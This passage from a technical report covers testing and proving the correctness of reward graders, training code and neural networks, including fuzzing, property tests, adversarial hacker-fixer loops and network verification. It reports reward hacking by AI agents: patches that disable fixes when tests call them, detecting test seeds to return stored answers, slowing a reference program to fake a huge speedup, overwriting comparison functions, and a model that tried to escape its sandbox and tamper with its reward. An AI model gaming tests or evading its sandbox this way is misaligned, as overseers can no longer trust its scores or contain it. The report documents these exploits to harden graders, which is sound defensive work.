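English descriptions also allow more than one reasonable reading. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 more guidance, the number of its specifications that counted as valid readings rose from 147 to 157, but the number that matched the reference fell from 59 to 56. They then asked it to list every admissible reading of the 105 problems that were still unmatched. Only 15 of its 290 candidates matched. The figure of 157 is less certain than the count of faulty references because the agents themselves judged which readings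 were valid, although the researchers inspected Claude's outputs.

A description like "the score is the number of correct answers" has the same problem, because it doesn't say whether a blank counts as wrong, whether a repeated answer counts twice or what happens to a ninth value. Someone has to decide each of these and write it into the specification. The property that Category Labs proved was true and useful, but the system still cancelled some transactions unnecessarily because nobody had specified that it shouldn't.

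Specifications are easy to write when the correct behaviour already exists in machine-readable form. Fuzz tests are one example. Translation is another, and Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that takes Rocq code and automatically generates the theorem that a correct Lean translation must satisfy. An engineer who rewrites a C grader in Rust could use the same idea to prove that the two versions agree. The theorem would have to be limited to submissions of at most eight values, because otherwise it would require the Rust version to reproduce the C version's overflow.

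Writing a precise specification can also help find bugs before anyone attempts a proof. Category Labs gave Claude Opus 4.8 the faulty C++ code and the design document, and the model failed to find the bug that had crashed the test node. When the company gave it the formal specification and asked for a proof sketch, it produced a bogus one. When the company asked it to look for a counterexample instead, it found the bug. The company warns that its trials are too few for firm conclusions, but asking for a counterexample first takes little effort, and the company has seen agents spend days trying to prove a false statement and then find a counterexample as soon as someone asked for one.

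### Review and upkeep

With a sound checker, people need to read only the theorem, the definitions it uses and the model of the machine, not 180 million lines of proof. That can still be a lot of work. In the libsignal project, agents flagged 1% of the codebase for human review, which is about 65,000 lines if the figure refers to the Lean code.

Someone also has to check that the running program matches the one in the theorem. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, produces cryptographic evidence that a particular language model generated a particular reply. The team proved the protocol's main properties in Lean. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. A person has to check this by reading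 the Lean statements. The team also wrote a slow checker in Lean, with a proof that it accepts only what the theorem covers, and compared it with the fast C++ version. The two agreed on every test proof, which is useful evidence but doesn't prove that they always agree.

Proofs need maintenance even if the code never changes. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (2026), by Ochem of AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, describes some memory-copying routines he had proved in SPARK seven years earlier. The code is still correct, but the latest version of the prover uses different search rules and can no longer complete the proof. He estimated that the repair would take several days and put it off until he could give it to an AI agent. He found the agent particularly effective because the code already contained its specifications and much of the reasoning.

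Repairs like this should take less work as proofs become easier to produce. When the code changes, a person still has to decide whether the old specification is right for the new version, and agents can't settle that by finding a proof. For a grader, an engineer can at least make the proof check part of the build, so that the harness won't run a changed grader until its proof passes again.

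## Testing components that have not been proved

Most graders, parsers and simulators have not been proved correct, so an engineer has to judge them by running them. A test needs an input and a way to decide whether the result is right. Both are harder to choose when a learning agent will use the component, because the agent may try inputs that no tester considered, and a wrong score can look like an ordinary one.

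### Inputs and expected results

A unit test calls one function with a fixed input and compares the result with an answer worked out in advance. For the scoring example, a tester might submit eight correct answers and expect 8. Boundary tests use values near the points where behaviour should change or where machine arithmetic overflows. The grader's behaviour should change when the count n exceeds 8, so the tester tries 7, 8 and 9. Wraparound happens near large powers of two, so the tester also tries every power of two up to 2^31 and the integers on either side of each.

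That list has fewer than 100 values, and four of them (2^30, 2^30 + 1, 2^31 and 2^31 + 1) get past the flawed size check. Random testing is far less effective, because a random count has a 27/2^32 chance, or about 6.3 in a billion, of being one of the 27 bad values. The chance that N random tests all miss these values is (1 − 27/2^32)^N, which falls to 5% only after about 480 million tests.

A property-based test replaces fixed answers with a statement that should be true for every input. A library such as Hypothesis, for Python, generates inputs until one makes the statement false, then looks for a simpler input that still fails. Useful properties for the grader include:

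- A submission with more than eight values scores 0 and leaves the record unchanged.
- Replacing one wrong answer with the right one raises the score by exactly 1.
- Grading the same submission twice gives the same score.

The original grader violates the first property as soon as the library generates a submission with nine values. If the first failing submission had 14 values, the library would reduce it to nine, which helps the engineer find the cause.

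Testers have no list of correct outputs for a simulator, but they can check whether its outputs obey the laws of physics. For example, a simulated creature should not gain more energy than its muscles put in, and an aircraft cannot stop on a carrier deck without some force on the cable. Checks like these would have flagged Sims's swimmers and Feldt's brake controllers.

The same approach works for a grader that contains a language model. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, takes sequences of actions known to be correct, alters them in ways that should or should not preserve correctness, and checks whether the grader gives the expected verdict. When an early version of this grader was used as a reward, the agent learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its answers, and the judging model accepted them. Small alterations to correct runs would probably not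 produce such answers. Adding a check on style stopped the exploit.

### Comparing two implementations

In a differential test, an engineer runs two programs on the same input and examines any disagreement, so nobody has to work out the answers in advance. The engineer can check a rewritten grader against the old one, or a fast grader against a slow, simple one written only for testing.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) used this method to look for weak tests in 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. A language model wrote patches intended to pass each task's tests without fixing the reported bug. Rajan ran each patch that passed, along with the reference fix, on 6 to 12 inputs and compared the results. Rajan also ran the reference fix twice and dropped any input that gave two different results, because randomness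 would otherwise look like a disagreement. In 22.4% of the tasks, a patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference fix. One such patch switched off the fix when it detected that particular test functions were calling it.

A disagreement isn't always an error. Rajan also examined 873 patches from the data used to train a public coding model. All had passed their tests but differed in wording from the reference fix. On inputs that the bug report described, 169 (19.4%) gave a different answer from the reference fix. A language model judged 60 of these to be wrong fixes, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. Many of the harmless ones differed only in details such as ordering or formatting. No person labelled the cases, so the number of wrong fixes is less certain than the number of disagreements. One wrong fix checked for the random seeds that the tests used and returned stored answers,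 which is a good reason to generate fresh random inputs for every grading run.

### One cycle of a fuzzer

Fuzzing automates the choice of inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the program and builds on them. Before it starts, the compiler adds instructions to the program that record which branches each run takes. One cycle then works as follows:

1. The fuzzer picks an input from its collection, which begins with a few valid examples.
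2. It makes a small change, such as flipping a bit, inserting some bytes or copying a piece from another input.
3. It runs the program on the changed input.
4. If the run reached a branch that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds the input to the collection. Otherwise it discards the input.
5. If the program crashed or hung, the fuzzer saves the input for an engineer to examine.

On a small program, a fuzzer can repeat this thousands of times a second.

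The bug in the flawed repair is much easier to trigger by altering a valid example than by choosing a count at random. Suppose a submission consists of a four-byte count followed by eight four-byte values, or 288 bits. Flipping either of the count's top two bits changes 8 to 2^30 + 8 or 2^31 + 8, and the flawed check accepts both. A random bit flip therefore triggers the bug about once in 144 tries, compared with once in 159 million for a random count.

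Coverage feedback doesn't help with that step, because no branch in the program marks progress from 8 towards 2^30. It helps when the faulty code lies behind other checks. If the parser requires a particular four-byte marker at the start of each submission, random bytes match it about once in 4.3 billion tries. But if it compares the marker one byte at a time, each correct byte leads to a new branch, and the fuzzer keeps the input that reached it. Each byte then takes about 256 well-placed guesses, or about 1,000 for the whole marker. Even a fuzzer that makes most of its changes to other bytes will get through quickly.

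The results also depend on the fuzz entry point. If it passes the declared count straight to the grader, a 36-byte submission is enough to trigger the bug. If it first checks that the submission contains as many values as it declares, triggering the bug takes a submission of at least 4 GB, which few fuzzers would try. The entry point should therefore make the same checks as the real harness. If it leaves some out, it produces failures that the agent can't cause, while extra checks hide failures that the agent could cause.

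### Making silent errors visible

The nine-value submission doesn't crash the original grader, so a basic fuzzer would not detect it. Sanitizers are compiler options, mainly for test builds, that add checks to a program and report violations. AddressSanitizer puts forbidden zones around blocks of memory and delays the reuse of freed blocks, which exposes most out-of-bounds accesses and uses of freed memory. It typically makes a program about twice as slow. MemorySanitizer detects decisions that depend on uninitialised memory, and ThreadSanitizer detects data races.

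AddressSanitizer misses the nine-value overflow because the write stays inside the record. The Clang array check described earlier catches it, and testers can turn that check on as part of UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer.

Another Clang option can catch the flawed repair by reporting every unsigned calculation that wraps. Most tools ignore this wrapping because the C language permits it. The product n × 4 wraps for every n from 2^30 upwards, which is three quarters of all 32-bit counts, so one random test with the option on has a 75% chance of exposing the flaw. The option also raises false alarms in code that wraps on purpose, such as hash functions.

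As with the no-crash theorems, catching logic errors also requires assertions in the fuzz entry point.

### How much a clean run of tests supports

Suppose a component fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes N tests in a row is (1 − p)^N. To put an upper limit on p with 95% confidence, a tester finds the value of p at which N passes would have only a 5% chance:

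- (1 − p)^N = 0.05
- N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
- p is about 3/N, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a thousand passes, the failure rate is probably below 0.3%, and after a million, below 3 in a million. The same formula gives the figure of 480 million tests for the flawed repair, which is 3 divided by 6.3 in a billion.

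The rule also shows why testing cannot establish extremely high reliability. Some safety-critical systems have had to meet a limit of 10^-9 failures per hour. Requirements like this prompted Littlewood and Strigini to start work on the problem two decades before their 2011 paper, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Demonstrating that rate by testing would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 340 years.

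Two papers from 1993 looked for a way around this and found none. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as developers fix bugs. These models still need far too much testing. The paper also considers running several separately written versions of a program, so that another can take over if one fails. The benefit depends on the versions failing independently, and nobody can confirm that at such low failure rates without a similarly impossible amount of testing. The same objection applies to differential tests, since two implementations can share a mistake.

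Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also considered arguments from a system's structure and from good engineering practice. They concluded that combining different kinds of evidence supports stronger claims, but still not claims of ultra-high dependability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software, but states that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

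A grader rarely needs a failure rate as low as 10^-9 per hour. If it will grade ten million attempts during a training run, 30 million tests without a failure would support an expectation of at most one failure, and a fast grader could complete those tests in about a day. The more serious problem is that this calculation assumes the agent's submissions will resemble the test inputs.

### Why the bound fails for a learning agent

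Testing the flawed repair on a million random counts has a 99.4% chance of missing the bug. If the tests miss it, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 3 in a million, which is correct for random counts, but an agent that has learned to send 2^30 triggers the bug every time.

The failure rate therefore depends on who chooses the inputs. Rajan's figure of 22.4% came from attacks by Claude Sonnet 4. When he repeated the experiment with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share of tasks where a wrong patch passed the tests rose to 57.8%, although the tests had not changed.

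The rule can still describe a particular attacker. If N independent attempts by one model all fail, its success rate per attempt is probably below 3/N, but a few failures are weak evidence. Zeng and colleagues, whose repaired graders appeared earlier, report that Claude Opus 5 originally exploited 295 tasks across three benchmarks without hints. After the repairs, it failed all three attempts on 201 of them. For any one of those 201 tasks, three failures show only that the success rate is probably below 63%. (The 3/N approximation is too rough for so few attempts, so this figure uses the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/3).) An agent in training may get many more than three attempts.

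The rule does work for faults that nobody is looking for. For example, it can estimate how often a grader times out on honest submissions, provided the test submissions are typical of honest ones.

### Using machine learning to find failures

Testers can search for failures in a component, just as a learning agent would. In the mid-2010s, researchers working on aircraft collision avoidance developed adaptive stress testing, in which a search algorithm controls the disturbances in a simulator, such as sensor noise and pilots' reactions. The algorithm received a reward for causing a near-collision, and a larger one if the sequence of events was likely, so it concentrated on failures that were likely to occur in practice.

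When failures are very rare, such a search has little to learn from. In 2018, a DeepMind team addressed this problem by studying where weaker versions of an agent had failed, then testing the finished agent in similar situations. In simulated driving and humanoid control, the method found failures orders of magnitude faster than random testing.

Another advantage of language models is that they can read source code and aim an input at a suspicious line. To measure this ability, *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026) gives a model an open-source project and an entry point with sanitizers, then scores it by how many distinct crashes it triggers. In 13 of the challenges, none of the three models tested triggered a crash. Counting crashes makes the scoring fairly objective, but it gives no credit for finding logic errors.

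The largest published search used Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic at first withheld from general release because of the risk of misuse. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects by May 2026. The table compares the May results with those that Anthropic (2026) published on its public dashboard in November.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
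|---|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because the November figures include other Claude models and leave out many reports that turned out to be duplicates. The reported findings are also not a subset of the confirmed ones, because by May Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,129 findings without independent review, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

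The 90.8% confirmation rate may describe only the best candidates. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports a warning from Echo, a software supply chain company, that the 1,900 reviewed findings were probably not a random sample. The rate therefore can't safely be applied to the other 21,119. Anthropic nevertheless made a similar projection for the most serious findings. Reviewers had confirmed 62.4% of the assessed ones as high or critical severity, so Anthropic estimated that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 findings the model had rated that way really were. The estimate is reasonable only if the assessed findings were typical of the rest. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also counts duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix as "confirmed".

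The model was less reliable at judging the severity of bugs. Of the 27 findings with public CVE records in May, it had rated eight as critical, and only one kept that rating after outside scoring. In one case, exploiting the bug required a privileged credential that an ordinary attacker would not have. Severity often depends on how people deploy a program, which the source code may not show. An engineer who asks a model to examine a grader should therefore tell it exactly which inputs and files the agent controls.

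In May, 6% of the reported bugs had a known patch. Anthropic gave three reasons: many reports were still within the usual 90-day period for a fix, some patches had not been counted, and volunteer maintainers were overloaded. By November the share had risen to 12%, so the 90-day period was probably not the main reason. Companies fixing their own code were much faster. Users of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. A team that owns its grader is in a similar position to these companies.

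Some of the published bugs closely resemble those in the scoring example. NSS, the cryptography library in Firefox, had an array with room for 22 items when 23 were possible. In wolfSSL, another cryptography library, a 32-bit total wrapped around on messages longer than 4 GB, which let an attacker forge an authentication code. A fuzzer is unlikely to try a message that long, but a model can detect from the code that the total is too narrow.

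### Attacking a grader before training

The most direct test of a grader is to have an agent attack it before training begins. Wang and colleagues' release checklist for benchmark designers includes such attacks. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version of the attack-and-repair cycle that Zeng and colleagues used. A hacker attacks the grader, a fixer repairs it, and a solver attempts the task honestly. A repair takes effect only if the solver still passes. The cycle repeats until the hacker fails three times in a row or reaches a limit.

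The hacker can read the grader's code, which partly makes up for the hacker being weaker than future agents. On a KernelBench task, such a hacker noticed that the score was the reference program's running time divided by that of the hacker's own program. It found the reference program in memory and slowed it down, for a reported speedup of 93,862 times. In 49 attempts without access to the code, no attacker found this exploit. Zeng and colleagues later measured the effect of access on Terminal-Bench. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 91.2% of its attempts on the repaired graders when the hacker in the cycle couldn't read the grader, compared with the 63.1% given earlier when the hacker could. Opus 5 itself could read the graders in both cases.

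Repeated attacks also found flaws that a single round of repair missed. In one task, the hacker replaced a comparison function from the NumPy library with one that did nothing. The fixer wrote its own comparison function, and the hacker overwrote that too. The fixer then put the comparisons directly into the tests, and the hacker turned to inventing answers, skipping tests and exiting early. Opus 5 failed in all three attempts against the final version, but succeeded in all three against a version that the fixer had repaired only once, using a batch of attacks collected in advance.

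Repairing a grader can easily make it too strict. Zeng and colleagues checked each repair in three ways: a review of the change, a replay of known honest solutions and a fresh attempt by a solver. Without these checks, Opus 5's success rate on honest attempts fell from 91.2% to 71.2%. Replay alone is not enough, because one repaired grader accepted all 11 stored solutions but excluded a file that a new, equally valid solution needed. Tests written by models need similar checks. In Rajan's experiments, 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote to block exploits also rejected the reference fix.

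Skipping this work can cause harm beyond false scores. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments with exploitable rewards. In later simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and was willing to tamper with its own reward function. The same model before this training, and several public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

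Anthropic automatically reviews its training environments before and during training. In April 2026, it froze changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It reinstated the flagged environments only after repair. Some flawed environments stayed in training too long because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. A warning that comes with a working exploit is harder to dismiss, because the reviewer can run the exploit and see the score.

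## Checking the training code and the trained network

A grader's score is only an input to training, so an engineer who trusts the grader still needs to check whether the training program computes what its developers intended and whether the trained network behaves acceptably. These checks need different methods, and passing one doesn't guarantee passing the other.

### Why training bugs stay hidden

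Unlike a parser, which often crashes when it has a bug, a training program with a bug usually keeps training. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, explain that a coding error can stall learning, but so can noisy data, a poor choice of model or numerical instability. Developers tend to blame these other causes first. In Theano, a machine learning library then almost ten years old, the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) for one model kept diverging partway through training. The team agreed that the library was probably at fault only after various experiments and a comparison with other systems, and they had not found the cause when Selsam and colleagues wrote.

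Training can reach the right answer even when the code computes the wrong gradient. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes, and training uses it to decide which way to adjust the parameters. In an example from Selsam and colleagues, a programmer writes the gradient of the softplus function, log(1 + e^x), as 1/(1 + e^x) instead of e^x/(1 + e^x). Suppose a program adjusts x to bring softplus(x) to 1. Both formulas are positive for every x, so the wrong one still moves x in the right direction, and with small steps x settles at the correct value of about 0.54. But if x starts at 5, the wrong gradient is 148 times too small. An engineer who saw such a slow start would probably increase the step size rather than look for a bug.

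A mis-scaled reward is just as hard to notice. Suppose a designer wants to award up to 8 points for passing tests and subtract 1 for every file that a coding agent changes unnecessarily. If the code divides the test points by 8 but not the penalty, one unnecessary change cancels the reward for a perfect solution. The agent may learn to change as little as possible, and its average reward will still rise during training.

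### Tests for training code

A gradient check compares the program's gradient with a direct measurement. The tester moves one parameter up and down by a small amount h, and divides the difference between the two function values by 2h. For softplus at x = 1 with h = 0.01, this gives (1.32058 − 1.30596)/0.02, or about 0.731. The correct formula also gives 0.731, but the wrong one gives 0.269. At x = 0 both formulas give exactly 0.5, so a tester who checked only that point would miss the error, and it is safer to check random points. The tester should also use 64-bit arithmetic, because in 32-bit arithmetic with an h of one millionth, rounding can distort the result by several per cent.

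A tester can check a program's hand-derived formula for an average over random quantities by comparing its result with an average over many random samples. Selsam and colleagues give an example in which the formula for the average log-density that a standard normal distribution assigns to samples from another normal distribution has one wrong sign. If the other distribution has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the faulty formula gives −0.92 and sampling gives about −1.92, but the two agree if the mean is 0.

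These checks compare one piece of code with another, so they can't reveal that the loss or reward itself is wrong, but a tiny task with a known answer can. Many training programs estimate the value of each state, the return the agent can expect from there, and multiply each reward by a discount factor for every step of delay. Suppose an agent walks through three states and earns a reward of 1 on leaving the last, with a discount factor of 0.9. The correct values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If the program learns 1, 1 and 1, it isn't applying the discount. If it learns 0.729, 0.81 and 0.9, it is discounting one step too many. Three zeros suggest that it drops the final reward.

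The code that handles the end of an episode needs its own test. If an agent earns 1 at every step forever and the discount factor is 0.9, each state is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An engineer might stop each episode after five steps for convenience. If the code treats this time limit as a real ending, the agent will learn a value of about 4.1 for the first step and 1 for the last.

Some conditions should hold in every training run, so the program can check them continuously:

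- Each attempt receives exactly one final reward, which carries that attempt's identifier.
- No reward arrives after an episode has ended.
- The rewards from the individual steps add up to the return that the learner uses.
- Every reward is a valid number within the declared range.
- In group relative policy optimization, the weights within each group add up to zero.

The identifier matters because the other conditions can all hold while the rewards go to the wrong attempts. If a bug shifts the eight rewards in a group by one place, the average and standard deviation don't change, and the weights still add up to zero. The agent then learns mostly from noise, and the bug can be mistaken for a difficult task. A simple test is to reward one marked attempt, run a single update, and check that this attempt has become more likely.

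Engineers can also compare two training programs. Both should start from the same weights and process the same data in the same order. They should stop after one update because small rounding differences can grow over a long run.

### Certigrad

Selsam and colleagues went further and proved a training algorithm correct. Their system, Certigrad, trains models that contain random steps, such as drawing a number from a normal distribution. The loss for such a model is an average over all possible draws. The program can't usually compute the gradient of that average exactly, so it estimates the gradient from samples. The main theorem, which Lean checked, is

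E[bprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇_θ E[cost(g, X)]

Here g is the model, θ its parameters, X the values one run produces, and E an average over the random draws. The right side is the true gradient of the average loss, and `bprop` is the code that estimates it. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased, because its errors average to zero.

The theorem has preconditions, including that the relevant gradients and integrals exist. The researchers wrote another program to prove these preconditions for particular models, and used it on the model in their experiments. They also wrote a faster version of the gradient code that saves intermediate results. While trying to prove it equivalent to the simple version, they found two errors in a short piece of code.

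To save work, they assumed the standard rules of calculus instead of deriving them. This is risky, because one carelessly stated rule can make every theorem worthless. For example, the rule that x/x = 1, without an exception for zero, is enough to prove that 0 = 1. Their first rules left out some conditions. Correcting the rules added two preconditions to the theorem but didn't change the code.

A single unbiased estimate can still be far from the true gradient. The theorem doesn't bound this error or guarantee that training will reach a good solution.

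The theorem is also about real numbers, which have unlimited precision, while the running program uses floating-point numbers. Selsam and colleagues acknowledge that replacing real numbers with floating-point ones "technically invalidates the specification", but they regard rounding as a separate, well-understood kind of error that further proofs could rule out. The program also relies on Eigen, an unverified library, for its matrix operations.

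Certigrad trained a small model of handwritten digits nearly as fast as TensorFlow, a standard library. Each pass through the data took 7% longer, and the loss fell at the same rate. The proof adds no running time because Lean checks it once in advance. However, the comparison used two CPU cores, so it provides little evidence about how much slower verified training would be on GPUs.

### Proofs about kernels and whole frameworks

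Modern training clusters use GPU kernels for the computations that Certigrad left to Eigen. Several groups published proof methods for kernels in 2025 and 2026, partly because language models now write so many kernels. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025) present Volta in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, which they describe as the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels. Volta tries to prove that two kernels compute the same function. It handles matrix multiplication, convolutions and several forms of attention, and for a defined class of kernels it can always determine whether the two are equivalent.

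Volta works only on kernels whose execution path is known in advance. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026) removes that restriction by modelling PTX, the low-level language into which NVIDIA's tools translate kernels. The model covers paths that depend on the data and several ways threads coordinate. The paper uses it to prove the correctness of simple versions of a matrix multiplication kernel, the attention algorithm FlashAttention, and a sequence of three kernels for a mixture-of-experts layer, which sends each input to a few specialised subnetworks. The proofs don't yet cover the heavily optimised kernels that large training runs use.

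*LARK* (2026) describes a system for verifying kernels written by language models. An agent must supply Lean proofs that the kernel matches its specification, and the system rejects any proof that contains `sorry` or a nonstandard axiom. A separate proof must show that the kernel has no data races. The proofs depend on a model of the machine, which remains in the trusted base and is reviewed by people and agents. The system also sets limits on how long a kernel may run. If a limit is too low, the proof fails, so a bad limit can't produce a false theorem.

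Proofs like these could strengthen the kernel graders described earlier. An equivalence proof covers negative inputs as well as positive ones, so requiring one would have ruled out the ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged. But it wouldn't stop an agent from tampering with the timer.

Rounding is harder to handle because an optimised kernel often adds numbers in a different order from the reference, so the two outputs differ slightly even when both kernels are acceptable. A proof must either assume exact real arithmetic or bound the difference. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) addresses floating-point verification using Lean and VerCors, a verifier for multithreaded programs.

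*TorchLean* (2026) is closer to a full successor to Certigrad. It lets programmers write models, optimizers and training loops inside Lean in the style of PyTorch. It translates supported programs into a graph of operations with a precise mathematical meaning, and checks results from outside tools against that meaning. The paper warns that a certificate for a network with the wrong padding or attention mask is still valid, "but not for the intended computation". Category Labs found the same gap between its model and its C++ code.

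### What it means to verify a network

Verifying a trained network means proving that for every input in a set X, the output lies in a set Y. For an image classifier, X might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most ε at each pixel, and Y might contain every output that keeps the same label. A verifier looks for a counterexample, an input in X whose output falls outside Y, or proves that none exists.

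Most leading tools use bound propagation, which carries limits on the inputs through the network layer by layer. For example, suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that lie between 0 and 1, and a single ReLU neuron that computes y = max(0, z), where z = x₁ − 2x₂ + 1. The network's output is y − x₁, and the goal is to prove that it never exceeds 1.5.

1. The simplest approach tracks a minimum and a maximum for each quantity. Here z lies between −1 and 2, so y lies between 0 and 2, and y − x₁ lies between −1 and 2. This doesn't prove the property, because the calculation ignores the fact that y can reach 2 only when x₁ is 1.
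2. A tighter approach bounds the neuron with a straight line. For z between −1 and 2, y never exceeds 2(z + 1)/3. Substituting for z gives y − x₁ ≤ (4 − x₁ − 4x₂)/3, which is at most 4/3. This proves the property.
3. To prove a limit of 1.1, the verifier has to split the problem. If z is at least 0, the output is 1 − 2x₂, which is at most 1. If z is negative, the output is −x₁, which is at most 0. The limit therefore holds, and the true maximum is 1.

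Splitting is exact but can take a lot of computation, because each neuron that could be on or off doubles the number of cases. With 300 such neurons, there could be 2^300 cases. Good bounds reduce the work by showing that many neurons are always on or always off, and by ruling out whole groups of cases at once.

### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

The field's classic example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It consists of 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Each network takes five inputs describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and produces five outputs, the lowest of which determines the turn advice. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver that extended a standard method for linear equations and inequalities to ReLU neurons. They used it to check ten properties of these networks. Individual checks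 took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

The same checks are now part of an annual contest, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each of the 186 ACAS Xu problems has a time limit of just under two minutes. The table lists some of the networks in the contest.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Problems |
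|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for simple control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 |
| Image generators with a second network that checks them | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Up to about 150,000 | 18 |

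The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with splitting and runs on GPUs. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple entry, which used bound propagation without splitting, found only 544 proofs. It ran on CPUs, which may explain part of the difference.

The 94% figure overstates what the tools can do with an arbitrary network. Participants voted on which problems to include in the main track, and almost a third of the problems concern the tiny sentence classifiers. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 is the largest network, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change, and the image generators have just five inputs that can vary. The same tool solved 2,575 problems in 2025, but comparing the two totals doesn't measure progress because the set of problems changed.

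The organisers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for the winner. Agate, an early prototype, had 955, partly because a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the tools don't have to supply a checkable proof when they report that no counterexample exists. The verifier therefore has to be trusted, unlike the agents that wrote proofs for Rocq or Lean to check. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal. They would be especially useful for tools like Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Vibecheck came second, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it.

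### When a proof fails in floating point

Many verifiers treat a network as if it computed with real numbers. The running network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit floating point, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this difference in an attack. They took images for which the verifier MIPVerify had reported that no small change could alter the label. They darkened each image until the verifier could only just reach the same conclusion. They then found the permitted change that came closest to altering the label, and made tiny random adjustments to the pixels until rounding errors changed the label.

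They tried this on 64 images with five ways of computing the same network, and in 82 of the 320 cases the network's answer changed, contradicting the verifier. A fast method called Winograd convolution failed in 32 of its 64 cases, while matrix multiplication on a GPU failed in eight. A theorem about a network is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the program and hardware that run the network.

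The attack needs inputs at the edge of what the verifier can prove, so rounding is unlikely to matter for a typical image. CROWN, an ancestor of the 2026 winner, uses looser bounds and couldn't prove any of the darkened digit images robust, so it didn't wrongly certify any of them. But Jia and Rinard also designed a network that CROWN did wrongly certify. That is a realistic threat if an agent supplies the network that an engineer wants to verify.

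Jia and Rinard warn that proving robustness for a slightly larger change than necessary provides no guarantee, because rounding errors have no general limit that a verifier could allow for. A sound verifier has to include the rounding errors of the particular program in its bounds, so switching to a faster convolution method or a lower-precision chip can invalidate the result. Engineers can instead restrict weights and activations to a few fixed levels so that rounding can't change the output, but this limits which networks they can use.

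The competition's organisers met the same difficulty in 2025, when some counterexamples worked on one machine but not on another (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 rules fix the software versions and accept counterexamples that narrowly miss, but don't penalise other tools for them. Ladner and colleagues admit that this makes the judging repeatable but doesn't settle whether a borderline counterexample is real.

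### Why no comparable proof exists for a large language model

Language models present two obstacles, and size is the more obvious one. Large models have billions of parameters, often hundreds of billions, while the models in the competition's transformer benchmark have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the designers made them shallow and narrow, and replaced one standard component with a simpler one, because transformers are hard to verify. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, which makes tight bounds harder to find than for ReLU neurons. A language model also runs once for each piece of text it writes, and each piece becomes part of the next input, so loose bounds would grow looser with every step.

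Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT* (Duong, Le and Nguyen, September 2026), whose subtitle describes it as a step towards verifying large GPT models. For bigger networks, some tools offer probabilistic guarantees based on samples of inputs. Like the rule of three, these guarantees hold only if future inputs resemble the samples.

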